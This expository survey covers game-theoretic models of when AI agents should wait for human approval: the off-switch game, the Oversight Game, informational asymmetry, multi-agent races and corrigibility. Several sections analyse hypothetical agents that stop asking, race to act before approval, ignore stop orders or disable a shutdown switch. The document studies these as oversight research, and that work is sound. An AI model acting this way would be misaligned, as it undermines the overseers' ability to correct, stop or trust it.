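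If one player's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed player can make every decision. An agent can always wait for a human who knows all that it knows, and it never needs to wait for one who knows nothing more. It would be natural to expect agents in between to ask a better-informed human more often, but a second version of the file-deletion example shows that they may ask her less. The human's computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the agent's code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

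| Version (seen by the human) | Type A (seen by the agent) | Type B (seen by the agent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. Under the best plan, the agent always asks and she approves only version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she sees the whole number and the agent still always asks, she approves 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. It rises further, to 8/6, if the agent runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, while she still refuses 1.0 and approves the other two. She then receives half as many requests as when she saw only the first digit.

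The gain comes from running type A code on version 1.0, which has a payoff of 1. When the agent always asks, the human has to refuse all code on version 1.0 because she cannot tell type A from type B, which has a payoff of -5. Under the new plan, the agent asks only when the code is type B, so its request signals the type. Once she can see the whole version number, that signal is worth more to her than a chance to veto type A.

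Taking information away from the agent can also make it ask less. In another example, an assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs does best to ask when there are few or some. If it cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it does best to ask only when there are few. More information for either player never lowers the payoff of the best plans, but it can make requests more or less frequent in those plans.

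### What a short approval message leaves out

The agent can address this by telling the human what it knows. In the first file-deletion example, if the request states whether the code is older or newer, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations. Always asking is then worth 2, compared with 1.75 for running older code without asking. In general, an agent that can tell a rational human everything it has seen can always wait for the human's decision without lowering the payoff.

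A channel with limited capacity can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the agent sees one of three cases and the human knows one of four equally likely private facts. The following table uses their payoffs and assumes a 10% chance of each rare case.

| The human's private fact | Rare case 1 (10%) | Rare case 2 (10%) | Common case (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | −100 | −1.25 |
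| Second | −100 | 50 | −1.25 |
| Third | −100 | −100 | 1.875 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

One payoff here differs from theirs. They give the third fact in the common case a payoff equivalent to 1.25 here, so a plan that always asks ties for best. Raising the payoff to 1.875 breaks the tie and preserves their finding.

If the agent can only ask "May I?", it does best to ask every time. The human approves only when she has the fourth fact, and the average payoff is 7.5. If the agent can attach one of two labels to its request, it does best to use them for the two rare cases, where a wrong approval loses 100, and to act without asking in the common case. The human then decides only 20% of cases, and the average payoff is 9.88, compared with 9.75 for the best two-label plan in which the agent always asks. With a third label, the agent can describe every case, so it asks every time again and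 the payoff rises to 10.38.

In another of the paper's games, letting the human send one of two messages before the agent chooses also has a surprising effect: the share of cases in which the agent waits rises from 20% to 40%. The examples show that adding a little detail to a request can reduce deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice.

The model also treats messages and answers as having no cost, and a small cost can undo the benefit of a full description. In the three-case game, always asking with three labels is worth 10.38 minus the cost of a request, while asking only in the rare cases is worth 9.88 minus a fifth of that cost. Once a request costs more than about 0.6, the agent does better by asking only in the rare cases. In the first file-deletion example, stating the type of code is no longer enough to keep the agent asking once each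 request costs 0.5 or more. Longer messages probably take longer to read, which makes these limits harder to meet.

A hurried human may also miss what the request implies. Garber and colleagues study a human who decides from her own information alone and ignores that the agent chose to ask. In one example, giving her more information lowers the average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because she begins to refuse a group of actions that are bad on average, including good ones that the agent would have picked out for her. An agent that asks only about unusual cases should therefore explain what is unusual about each one.

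An approval message can be short if it contains the facts that would change the answer. "Run the script, which works only on version 2.0?" takes a second longer to read than "Run the script?", but it includes the fact the human needs to judge correctly. For a hotel booking, that fact might be the cancellation terms or the name of an unfamiliar website. Rob can choose these facts well only if he knows what might matter to Alice. If he doesn't know that a booking site could be fraudulent, he has no reason to mention that he hasn't used this one before.

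## When is it worth the human's while to check?

So far, Alice has considered every request that Rob sent. She could instead approve requests without reading them. Her answer would then no longer depend on U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such an answer gives an agent no reason to wait. If Alice automatically approves the hotel, waiting is worth 10, the same as booking without asking, so any cost of asking makes booking without asking the better choice.

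Suppose Alice is initially as unsure as Rob about the hotel's value to her, and can learn it only by reading the details. Each request reduces her payoff by 1 whether or not she reads them, and reading reduces it by another 2. If Rob asks and she reads, the expected payoff is 18 − 3 = 15. If he asks and she approves without reading, it is 9. Once a request has arrived, she should read the details as long as doing so reduces her payoff by less than 8. This limit is again Δ, because the veto has the same value whoever bears the burden of obtaining it.

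Rob can't be sure that Alice will read his request, though. If she reads a share h of his requests, asking is worth 9 + 6h, so he should ask only if she reads more than one in six. Alice may also have to decide whether to be available before she knows if Rob will ask, and if he doesn't, she wastes an evening waiting. Each of them therefore has a reason to make the effort only if the other does too.

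### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study this problem over many steps. They leave a trained agent's behaviour unchanged and add a layer that decides when it should defer. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to "play" (carry it out) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. So if the agent asks when the human isn't overseeing, it acts anyway, as it would under the "go ahead" timeout rule.

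The human and the agent choose at the same time because a person can't watch every decision as it happens. Overman and Bayati give the human no way to override an agent that plays, to isolate the agent's incentive to defer in settings where stopping it by force would be impractical or impossible.

The off-switch game is the special case of the Oversight Game with one round, in which the human always oversees and can only approve the action or shut the agent down. The agent's reason to defer differs, though. In the Oversight Game, it asks when the reward its designers chose makes asking worthwhile. It isn't uncertain about the human's preferences and doesn't try to learn them.

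In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward at each step:

R = −λ·[an unsafe action goes ahead] − c_ask·[the agent asks] − c_over·[the human oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. λ is the penalty for a violation, c_ask is the cost of asking, and c_over is the cost of checking. The human incurs c_over even if the agent plays, so checking on an agent that doesn't ask is wasted effort. Designers have to list the unsafe actions in each situation, but they don't need to know the reward the agent originally learned from.

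This formula does not reward finishing the task. A human who shuts the agent down at the first risky step incurs two small costs and none afterwards. In a separate theorem, Overman and Bayati show that the total loss in task performance is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest loss from a single correction, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 times that largest loss. The bound is not very informative about shutdowns unless stopping is nearly as good as carrying on.

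### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation while the human's behaviour stays the same. Under two conditions, a switch that raises the agent's value does not lower the human's.

The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that there is one function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's value whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Each player's value is therefore the potential plus a remainder that the player can't affect. The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. This rules out a human who benefits just from being asked.

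The agent's remainder depends only on the human's behaviour, which has not changed, so any rise in the agent's value comes from a rise in the potential. The human's value is the potential plus her own remainder. Since the potential has risen and her remainder has not fallen, her value has not fallen.

Both conditions hold automatically if the players share a reward, but the theorem then adds very little, since two players with the same payoff can't gain at each other's expense. It would be more useful if it covered players who want different things. Overman and Bayati offer an example in which the human can only allow the action or shut the agent down, and the agent loses nothing by asking. They also assume that the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent, which excludes the most worrying case, an action that is good for the agent and bad for her.

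Requiring a potential is even more restrictive. In a one-round version of this example, let the action be worth v_A to the agent and v_H to the human. Suppose the players start at play and trust, then switch one at a time: the agent to asking, the human to overseeing, the agent back to playing, and the human back to trusting. The switching player's payoff changes by 0, −v_H, +v_A and 0, respectively. If the game has a potential, these changes must sum to zero because the players end where they started, so v_A = v_H. The example therefore covers only players who agree on what the action is worth, at least in one round. Overman and Bayati's proof for the example derives the ask-burden assumption but assumes that a potential exists.

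The paper also proves a weaker result for games without an exact potential. Suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. If the agent stops asking because that benefits it, the human's total discounted reward falls by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 200, which is four times the penalty for a violation in the paper's first experiment.

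Theorem 2 applies to players who share the reward. A pair of policies is safe if it never lets an unsafe action go ahead. If safe pairs exist, the one with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing is stable within the safe set, meaning that neither player alone can reduce the cost without making a violation possible. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because safe pairs never incur the penalty and so differ only in that cost. The theorem doesn't establish that two players will find such a pair.

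### Two stable outcomes

Take a single round in which the proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The penalty is 50, asking and overseeing each cost 0.1, and a check always prevents the violation. The expected payoffs to both players are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Ask and oversee is an equilibrium and is far better than any other combination, but play and trust is also an equilibrium. If the agent starts asking while the human still trusts, the request lowers the payoff by 0.1 and prevents nothing. The same is true if the human starts checking an agent that never asks.

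Theorem 1 holds here but doesn't help. If the human trusts, the agent raises both players' payoffs from −5.1 to −5 when it stops asking. Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a series of such changes, so an agent can stop asking in one situation after another without lowering the human's value at any step. If she never checks, the series can end with an agent that never asks. Theorem 2 also holds, since ask and oversee is the only safe pair and is stable.

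Play and trust remains stable however large the penalty is, because neither player can prevent the violation alone. A large enough penalty does make the best pair safe. Overman and Bayati show that if every unsafe pair has at least a probability η of a violation, this happens once λ exceeds (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η). Their result leaves out players who randomise, but in one round no random mixture can beat the best fixed pair. In the one-round case γ is 0 and η is 0.1, so the threshold is 2. A penalty of 50 is far above that, which guarantees that ask and oversee is the best pair but not that it is the only stable one.

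The order of moves matters more. The bad outcome occurs only because the human must decide whether to check before she knows whether the agent will ask. If she could wait for a request, she would check, giving up 0.1 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and the agent would foresee this and ask.

### Which outcome do learners reach?

Overman and Bayati train the two players by independent policy gradient, where each player gradually shifts towards the choices that have earned it more. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved that this method reaches an approximate equilibrium in any Markov potential game. To ensure that no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, the method needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε² if the players can calculate their gradients exactly, and to 1/ε⁶ if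 they estimate them from samples. But Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria can have different values, and their theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach.

Learners can easily reach the wrong equilibrium. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two players each get 4 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Against a partner who chooses at random, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5, so both players drift towards B and end up with 2 each instead of 4. Christianos and colleagues found that many established learning algorithms settle on this worse equilibrium.

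The one-round oversight game also has a better and a worse equilibrium, but its payoffs make the better one easier to reach. If the human oversees with probability h, asking beats playing by 5h − 0.1, so the agent learns to ask if h is above 2%. Likewise, the human learns to oversee if the agent asks more than 2% of the time. Players who start at random are well above both thresholds. If the penalties for asking and overseeing are equal, a random start leads both players towards ask and oversee whenever that is the better outcome.

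People and deployed agents don't start at random, however. A human who has approved requests without reading them for months may check fewer than 2% of them, and an agent that has worked with her may have almost stopped asking. From there, both learn from experience to make even less effort.

To fix this, Christianos and colleagues train each player as if the others will respond in the best possible way to its choice. In the stag hunt, A then appears to be worth 4 and B only 3, so both players learn to choose A. An agent trained this way would ask, expecting the human to check. The method works if every player is a program that learns the same way. But a person who has stopped checking won't start again just because the agent assumes she will, and until she does, each request lowers the payoff by 0.1 and achieves nothing.

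### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on its route without retraining it. If the agent asked and the human oversaw, the system replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. This represents a human who can recognise danger but doesn't know the way to the goal. The penalty and the two costs were the same as in the one-round example, and each step cost another 0.05.

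Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. The agent's rate of asking and the human's rate of checking each fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%. In a variant, only the agent was penalized for requests (0.05 each) and only the human was penalized for checks (0.5 each). The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human checked at about 32%, so she ignored at least a fifth of its requests, but there were still no violations.

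The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant works with simulated tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, a user wants smart-lock access for everyone invited to tonight's party, but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when the access should end. Overman and Bayati had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, turn each scenario into a series of about ten steps, typically with two risky ones. At a risky step, going ahead without a joint check had a 70% to 95% chance of incurring a penalty of 18 to 50. Asking and overseeing each subtracted 3 from the reward, and completing the task earned up to 30.

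Overman and Bayati used two versions of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, to play the agent and the human. They trained the versions separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The results below are averages over ten training runs.

| Type of step | Both players' rates at the start | Agent asks after training | Human oversees after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | about 85% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
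| Safe | 40–50% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. Overman and Bayati don't report how many violations remained, but their figures for each run imply that about 0.8% of risky steps went ahead without a joint check. Given the chances of harm, violations would occur at between 0.6% and 0.8% of risky steps.

For comparison, they calculated what simpler strategies would be worth in the smart-lock scenario. Never asking or overseeing is worth −32, because the expected penalties of 62 outweigh the 30 for completing the task. Asking and overseeing at every step is worth about −18. They put selective oversight at about +21, but they deducted only 3 for each joint check and left out the 30% chance that the human halts the task. For constant oversight, they deducted 6 for each joint check and included that chance. By the method they used for constant oversight, selective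 oversight is worth about 10.5, which is still much better than either alternative.

These experiments are weak evidence about the coordination problem, because the players started close to the good outcome. When the assistant has to identify the party guests, for example, a joint check avoids an expected penalty of 32. A request carries a penalty of 3, so it is worth making if the human oversees more than about 9% of the time. The untrained models intervened at about 85% of risky steps, because they were instructed to intervene when an action was risky or unclear. They also read the same description of each step, so whatever alerted one of them to a danger was visible to the other. Overman and Bayati call the ten runs "successful" but don't state whether any others failed, and a failed run could be one in which the players settled on play and trust.

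Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a language model played the human, and they leave tests with real people to future work. They address only "passive" loss of control, in which people trust an agent too much or can't keep up with its decisions. Their agent cooperates, and they regard defences against one that deliberately evades oversight as separate, complementary research. They treat the conditions of their theorems as specifications for designers to meet, not as facts about existing systems.

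The lay summary of *The Oversight Game* for the machine-learning conference ICML says the work is motivated by the concern that a human who is asked too often stops giving useful responses. The game also leaves this effect out, since the cost of a request doesn't depend on how many came before it. In one of the ten runs, the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps and the human oversaw 1.5% of safe steps. She therefore ignored more than nine in ten needless requests, yet still oversaw every risky step. A real person might not stay so alert. Later sections cover what is known about approval fatigue with deployed agents.

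### When a request tells the human nothing

A human who is neither tired nor careless can also have good reason to ignore requests. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adapts the Oversight Game to an agent that knows something about its proposal that the human can't discover even by checking.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the operator can't see this from the floor. Fetching the item is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't, and stopping the robot is worth 0. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is faulty, so she expects fetching the item to be worth 49. She would stop the robot only if she put that chance above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

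A request costs 100, while overseeing costs nothing. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence, she still expects the retrieval to be worth 49 and lets it go ahead. The robot foresees this and doesn't ask, even when it knows that the bracket will give way. In that case the shelf collapses, although the operator could have stopped the retrieval at no cost.

The solution is for both to understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty. A request then proves that there is danger, so the operator stops the retrieval, and the expected payoff rises from 49 to 271. Tong also considers a robot that isn't sure whether its operator would mind the consequences. If there is a 50% chance that she would, the average gain from asking is 96. Asking is worthwhile as long as this chance is above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare faulty brackets are, because the robot asks only when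 it has found a fault.

Needless requests make each request weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose 5% of brackets are faulty, and the robot asks about all of these and some sound ones. Once it asks about more than roughly 10% of the sound brackets, the chance of a fault after a request drops below 34%. A perfectly attentive operator would then let every retrieval go ahead, including the dangerous ones. Designers therefore have a reason to limit requests even if each one takes almost none of the operator's time. Tong recommends making requests credible, for example by keeping them scarce.

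If the same hazard persists across rounds, the operator can also learn about it from accidents. A faulty bracket causes a dropped item or a collapse 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so she would usually discover the fault after one retrieval, but only through a serious accident. Subtler hazards take much longer to detect. If a fault only raises the chance of a visible problem from 1% to 2%, Tong's formula implies that an operator who starts out 5% sure of a fault would need between about 580 and 760 retrievals on average to become 34% sure.

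The robot can speed this up by asking even though the operator will ignore the request this time. Tong assumes that the operator will take the request into account from the next round on. The robot loses 100 by making a request that doesn't prevent the current accident, but the operator stops the retrieval in every later round. If the next round counts 90% as much as the current one, this policy is better than never asking when the chance that she would mind the consequences is above 13%.

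If the players repeat the one-round example, the same reasoning can lead them out of play and trust. A request that the human ignores lowers the payoff by 0.1. If it leads her to check from then on, and the agent keeps asking, the payoff in every later round rises by 4.8. An agent that looks ahead therefore has a reason to ask a human who isn't checking yet. In Tong's model, one request is enough to show the human that checking is worthwhile, because every round has the same fault. Rob's proposals differ from one another, so Alice would have to read several of his requests to tell whether they were usually worth reading.

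## What happens when another agent will not wait?

Suppose Alice reads every request with care, but only one room is left and another guest's assistant wants it too. If that assistant has a probability r of booking the room before Alice replies, waiting is worth 18(1 − r) to Rob. The rival has the same effect as a delay factor of 1 − r, so the same limits apply. Rob waits if r is below 44%, and the more confident Rob waits only if r is below 1.2%.

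Unlike a slow reply, r can depend on what the other assistant expects Rob to do. Suppose both assistants choose at the same moment and hold the same beliefs about their own humans, who never make mistakes and reply at the same time. An assistant that books at once gets the room ahead of one that waits, and any tie is settled by a coin toss. Rob's expected payoffs are:

| | Other assistant books | Other assistant waits |
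|---|---|---|
| Original Rob books | 5 | 10 |
| Original Rob waits | 0 | 12.6 |
| Confident Rob books | 20 | 40 |
| Confident Rob waits | 0 | 22.3 |

If both original assistants wait, Rob gets 12.6 instead of 18 because there is a 60% chance that the other guest also approves, in which case Rob loses the room half the time. Both waiting and both booking are equilibria here, since neither assistant gains by changing its choice alone. Rob waits if he thinks the chance that the other assistant will book is below 34%.

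For two confident assistants, booking is better whatever the other does. Each books and expects 20, although each would expect 22.3 if both waited. Reassuring Rob that the other assistant will wait would not help, because he would still expect 17.7 more from booking than from waiting. For both to wait, something outside the game has to change the payoffs.

Economists call this kind of race pre-emption. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on investment timing, recounts Fudenberg and Tirole's classic result that two firms competing to move first use up the whole advantage of doing so, and each ends up with the payoff of the firm that moves second. Uncertainty about an irreversible investment gives a firm a reason to wait, but Steg (2015) notes in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* that mutual pre-emption destroys value.

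### When each side expects the other to act

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether agents that would each wait for a human when alone still wait in a group. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two nations' cyber systems, both designed to wait for human guidance. Each nation gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2.

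A system does better by waiting if the other waits (6 against 4) and by acting if the other acts (3 against 2). Each should therefore wait if it thinks the chance that the other will act is below two thirds. If both think the chance is higher, both act, and each nation gets half of what it would have got if both had waited. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a direct case of its model, in which all agents receive the same payoff.

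Fear can build on itself, even when the limit is as high as two thirds. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could become victims of each one's fear of what the other fears. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found conditions under which an arms race is certain even though both players almost certainly prefer that neither side arms, and each has only a small chance of being a type that always arms.

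The same thing can happen to booking assistants. Suppose 5% of them are so confident that they always book, while the rest each have a limit like Rob's, with the limits spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Assistants with limits below 5% book because 5% already do, which raises the share that books to 9.75%. Waiting is now too risky for those with limits between 5% and 9.75%, so they book as well and the share reaches 14.3%. This continues until every assistant books. If all the cautious assistants had Rob's limit of 34%, the process would never start and the share would stay at 5%.

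### When willingness to wait carries over to a group

In the formal model of Agrawal and colleagues, one human oversees two agents, which simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off. All three receive the same payoff, which depends on which actions go ahead. The agents can have different beliefs about this payoff, and each knows the other's beliefs. The human sees the true payoffs but makes mistakes according to the logistic rule with error parameter β. If both agents wait, she can allow both actions, either one or neither.

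Under Theorem 1, a single agent with a bell-shaped belief waits if the belief's mean μ and standard deviation σ satisfy |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Theorem 2 covers additive payoffs, where two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. If each agent would wait when the other is off, each also waits when the other acts or waits. This is because the other agent's choice adds the same amount to all three of an agent's options, so it does not change how they compare. Both agents waiting is then an equilibrium. If each strictly prefers waiting when the other is off, it is the only equilibrium in which neither randomises. The result holds for any belief with a finite average, bell-shaped or not, and for any number of agents.

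If payoffs are not additive and another agent will act, an agent has to consider its marginal contribution, which is the value its action adds to the other's. It waits exactly when it would wait alone with an action worth as much as that contribution. Suppose σ and β are 1, and two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 waits when alone. If the other agent acts, the first agent's expected contribution is 0.55, which is above the limit for waiting, so it acts too.

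The paper's main example concerns two advertising campaigns under one marketing manager. If both run, 40% of the budget goes to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2, so their joint value is 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β again equal to 1. Each cell gives agent 1's estimate of the payoff, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
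|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is switched off, each agent narrowly prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), but the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to act. Neither agent will switch off, because waiting is always better. Agent 1 then does better by acting, whether agent 2 acts or waits. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but it expects agent 1 to act, so it acts too. By their own estimates, both would do better if both waited.

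If campaign 2 is going to run anyway, adding campaign 1 moves 40% of the budget to a campaign that agent 1 thinks is better by 0.96. The expected marginal gain is 0.384 with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting is only 0.16. Agent 1 therefore acts because it is too sure that campaign 1 is better than campaign 2 to let the manager choose, even though it is unsure enough about campaign 1 on its own to ask about it.

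Theorem 3 shows in general that, for some payoffs and beliefs, each agent would wait if it were alone, but both waiting is not the only equilibrium. It does not show how common such cases are. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and report failures under several other ways of combining values. But a small departure from additivity matters only to agents near their limit. A bonus of 0.15 would not change the decision of an agent with a mean of 0.2. In the advertising example, if the agents expected 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.48 and −0.48, neither would act even if the other did.

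The failure to wait also depends on the manager making mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues show that if she made none and the agents knew all the values, neither agent could do better than wait. This holds even if the agents are uncertain about the values, because a manager who always picks the best available option does at least as well as an agent that picks for her. In the contest for the last room, by contrast, both humans are perfect and the confident assistants still book without waiting. Waiting there loses the room, a loss that the formal model leaves out because it includes neither time nor rival interests. The theorems therefore prove that agents with a shared goal can fail to wait for an error-prone human, but they don't prove the case of the two nations.

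### A human who is right with probability p

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two actions or ask the human which to take. With probability p the human is rational and picks the better action. Otherwise she picks the worse one, so her choice is a coin toss when p is one half. Dable-Heath et al. call the game corrigible only if it has a single equilibrium, in which both agents ask.

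In one version, a defender, such as an agent protecting a computer network, faces an attacker, and only the defender can ask a human for help. The paper's theorem gives two inequalities for when it should ask, which reduce to one rule. Let G be the average gain from choosing the second action over the first, counting cases where the second is worse as zero, and let L be the same figure for choosing the first over the second. The defender should ask if p exceeds max(G, L) / (G + L). As in the original game, any real doubt about which action is better is enough reason to ask a perfect human, but the defender never gains by asking one who chooses at random. For Rob, G and L are 18 and 8, so p must exceed 69%, which matches the maximum error rate of 31% found earlier.

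The defender's human sees the attacker's move before she answers, so the defender loses no time by asking. In a real intrusion, the attacker could do damage while she reads, and that damage would be a reason not to ask.

In another version, two industrial robots share a payoff but are unsure which of two resources each should process. If they think the two possible sets of payoffs are equally likely, both ask when p is above two thirds. This threshold is the same whatever the other robot does because both sets of payoffs are additive, which is consistent with Theorem 2 of Agrawal and colleagues.

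The results change when the robots think their interests might conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues found regions where a robot asks less often as the human becomes more rational, though there was still a region where both always ask. The drop in asking is odd and calls for caution, because the model overstates what a human can do for agents that want different things. In the conflicting game, the two robots' payoffs always add up to 5, but the model gives each of them 4 when both ask a rational human, which no pair of actions could produce.

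Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect agents that learn from an imperfect human to become sure of her preferences and eventually stop asking. They suggest limiting how far the agents can move from their original beliefs, but do not test this.

### Getting both agents to wait

Agrawal and colleagues propose several remedies for future work, including rewarding waiting or, equivalently, penalizing acting without approval. In the advertising example, a penalty of 0.05 makes it an equilibrium for both agents to wait, but it is still an equilibrium for both to act. With a penalty of 0.1, the only equilibrium is for both to wait. For the two confident booking assistants, the penalty would have to exceed 20 to make waiting the best choice for each regardless of what the other does. Any such penalty requires that someone can detect an agent that acts without approval.

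Designers could also make the payoffs closer to additive. If each advertising campaign had its own budget, neither would take money from the other, and both agents would wait. Designers can't do this for two assistants trying to get the same room.

One agent could also visibly commit to waiting. This would work for the two nations, since the best reply to a system that is sure to wait is to wait. In the advertising example, it works only if agent 1 commits first. If agent 2 committed to waiting, agent 1 would act and leave agent 2 with 0.03, less than the 0.10 it would get by acting. The commitment also has to be binding, because agent 1 would gain by acting once agent 2 had agreed to wait. Seeing that a rival has sent a request gives little assurance if the rival can still reverse its decision to wait. Among confident booking assistants, if only one promises to wait, the other books the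 room, so they need an agreement that binds both.

Agents could instead tell each other what they plan to do. Baliga and Sjöström show that even non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero, if players who always arm are rare enough. But a system that intends to act also gains if the other waits, so it has a reason to promise to wait. Agrawal and colleagues warn that communication needs careful design to prevent such misrepresentation.

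Equal delays, which Agrawal and colleagues do not discuss, would remove the advantage of booking first. Suppose the hotel collects requests until the evening, by which time both humans have replied, and then draws lots. If the other assistant waits for approval, the original Rob gets 12.6 by waiting and 7 by requesting the room without approval. If the other assistant doesn't wait, he gets 9 by waiting and 5 by requesting without approval. Waiting is also better for the confident Rob, but by less than 0.3, so even a small cost of asking would make requesting without approval better for him again. The rule has to cover every assistant, since one that could book before the evening would take the room.

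Enforcing such a rule is harder when no one has authority over both sides. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis attributes the same problem between states to the lack of any body that can make and enforce international law. Outside enforcement may help before anyone uses it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel modeled two groups that can attack each other and found that expecting a peacekeeping intervention may improve the incentives for peace.

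Agrawal and colleagues leave open the case in which agents serve different people, and expect it to be harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, adds that harmful behaviour between such agents can arise while they run, without the people they serve specifying it or knowing about it. Alice and the other guest could agree in good faith that their assistants will wait, and still not know that one assistant has stopped waiting.

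## Is an agent that acts without asking still corrigible?

An assistant that no longer waits for approval may still stop when someone tells it to. The off-switch game can't represent this, because its option of acting directly covers three different things Rob might do:

- Not asking: Rob books the hotel without sending Alice a request, but she can still step in.
- Ignoring a stop order: Alice tells Rob not to book, and he books anyway.
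- Disabling the switch: Rob makes sure that no order can stop him, for example by blocking Alice's messages.

All three have a payoff of U in the game, which ends as soon as the agent acts. The payoffs differ once Alice can step in unprompted. Suppose she never makes mistakes and has a 25% chance of noticing an unrequested booking in time, at no extra cost to her. Her veto then prevents a quarter of the average loss of 8, which raises the value of booking without asking by 2, to 12. If asking costs 12, it is worth only 6, so Rob doesn't ask.

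If Alice then tells him to stop, he learns that the hotel would be worth −20 on average, while obeying is worth 0. The asking cost doesn't affect this comparison, because she has already given her attention. Disabling the switch would reduce the value of booking from 12 to 10. So an asking cost alone, however high, gives Rob a reason not to ask but no reason to ignore an order or disable the switch.

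Rob has a reason to ignore a stop order if he still expects the hotel to be worthwhile after hearing it, which requires that Alice can be wrong. The original Rob again reaches that point at an error rate of 31%, whatever asking costs. If asking costs 5 and Alice rarely notices bookings on her own, he stops asking at an error rate of about 12%, so between 12% and 31% he acts without asking but still obeys a stop order. He might also ignore a stop order because there are more rounds to play, as in Freedman and Gleave's 100-round game.

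Disabling the switch helps Rob only if he would want to ignore a shutdown order but couldn't. Suppose the more confident Rob thinks U lies between −10 and +90, and Alice has a 25% chance of stepping in and is wrong 10% of the time. A switch he can't ignore then lowers his expected payoff by 0.9, so he would disable it if doing so reduced his payoff by less than that.

### What the 2015 definition requires

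*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

For the narrower problem of a shutdown button, the paper lists five requirements for the agent's utility function. It should give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to prevent or cause the press. It should give the agent a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

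Neither list mentions prior approval. In the paper's model, the agent acts first, the programmers then decide whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. Rob can book without asking and still meet every requirement if he stops when told and doesn't hide what he is doing. Constant requests can even conflict with the requirement to pursue the normal goal, if they get in the way of the task. But if the room is non-refundable, Alice can no longer correct the decision once Rob has paid. Acting without asking therefore fits the 2015 definition better when she can still undo the result.

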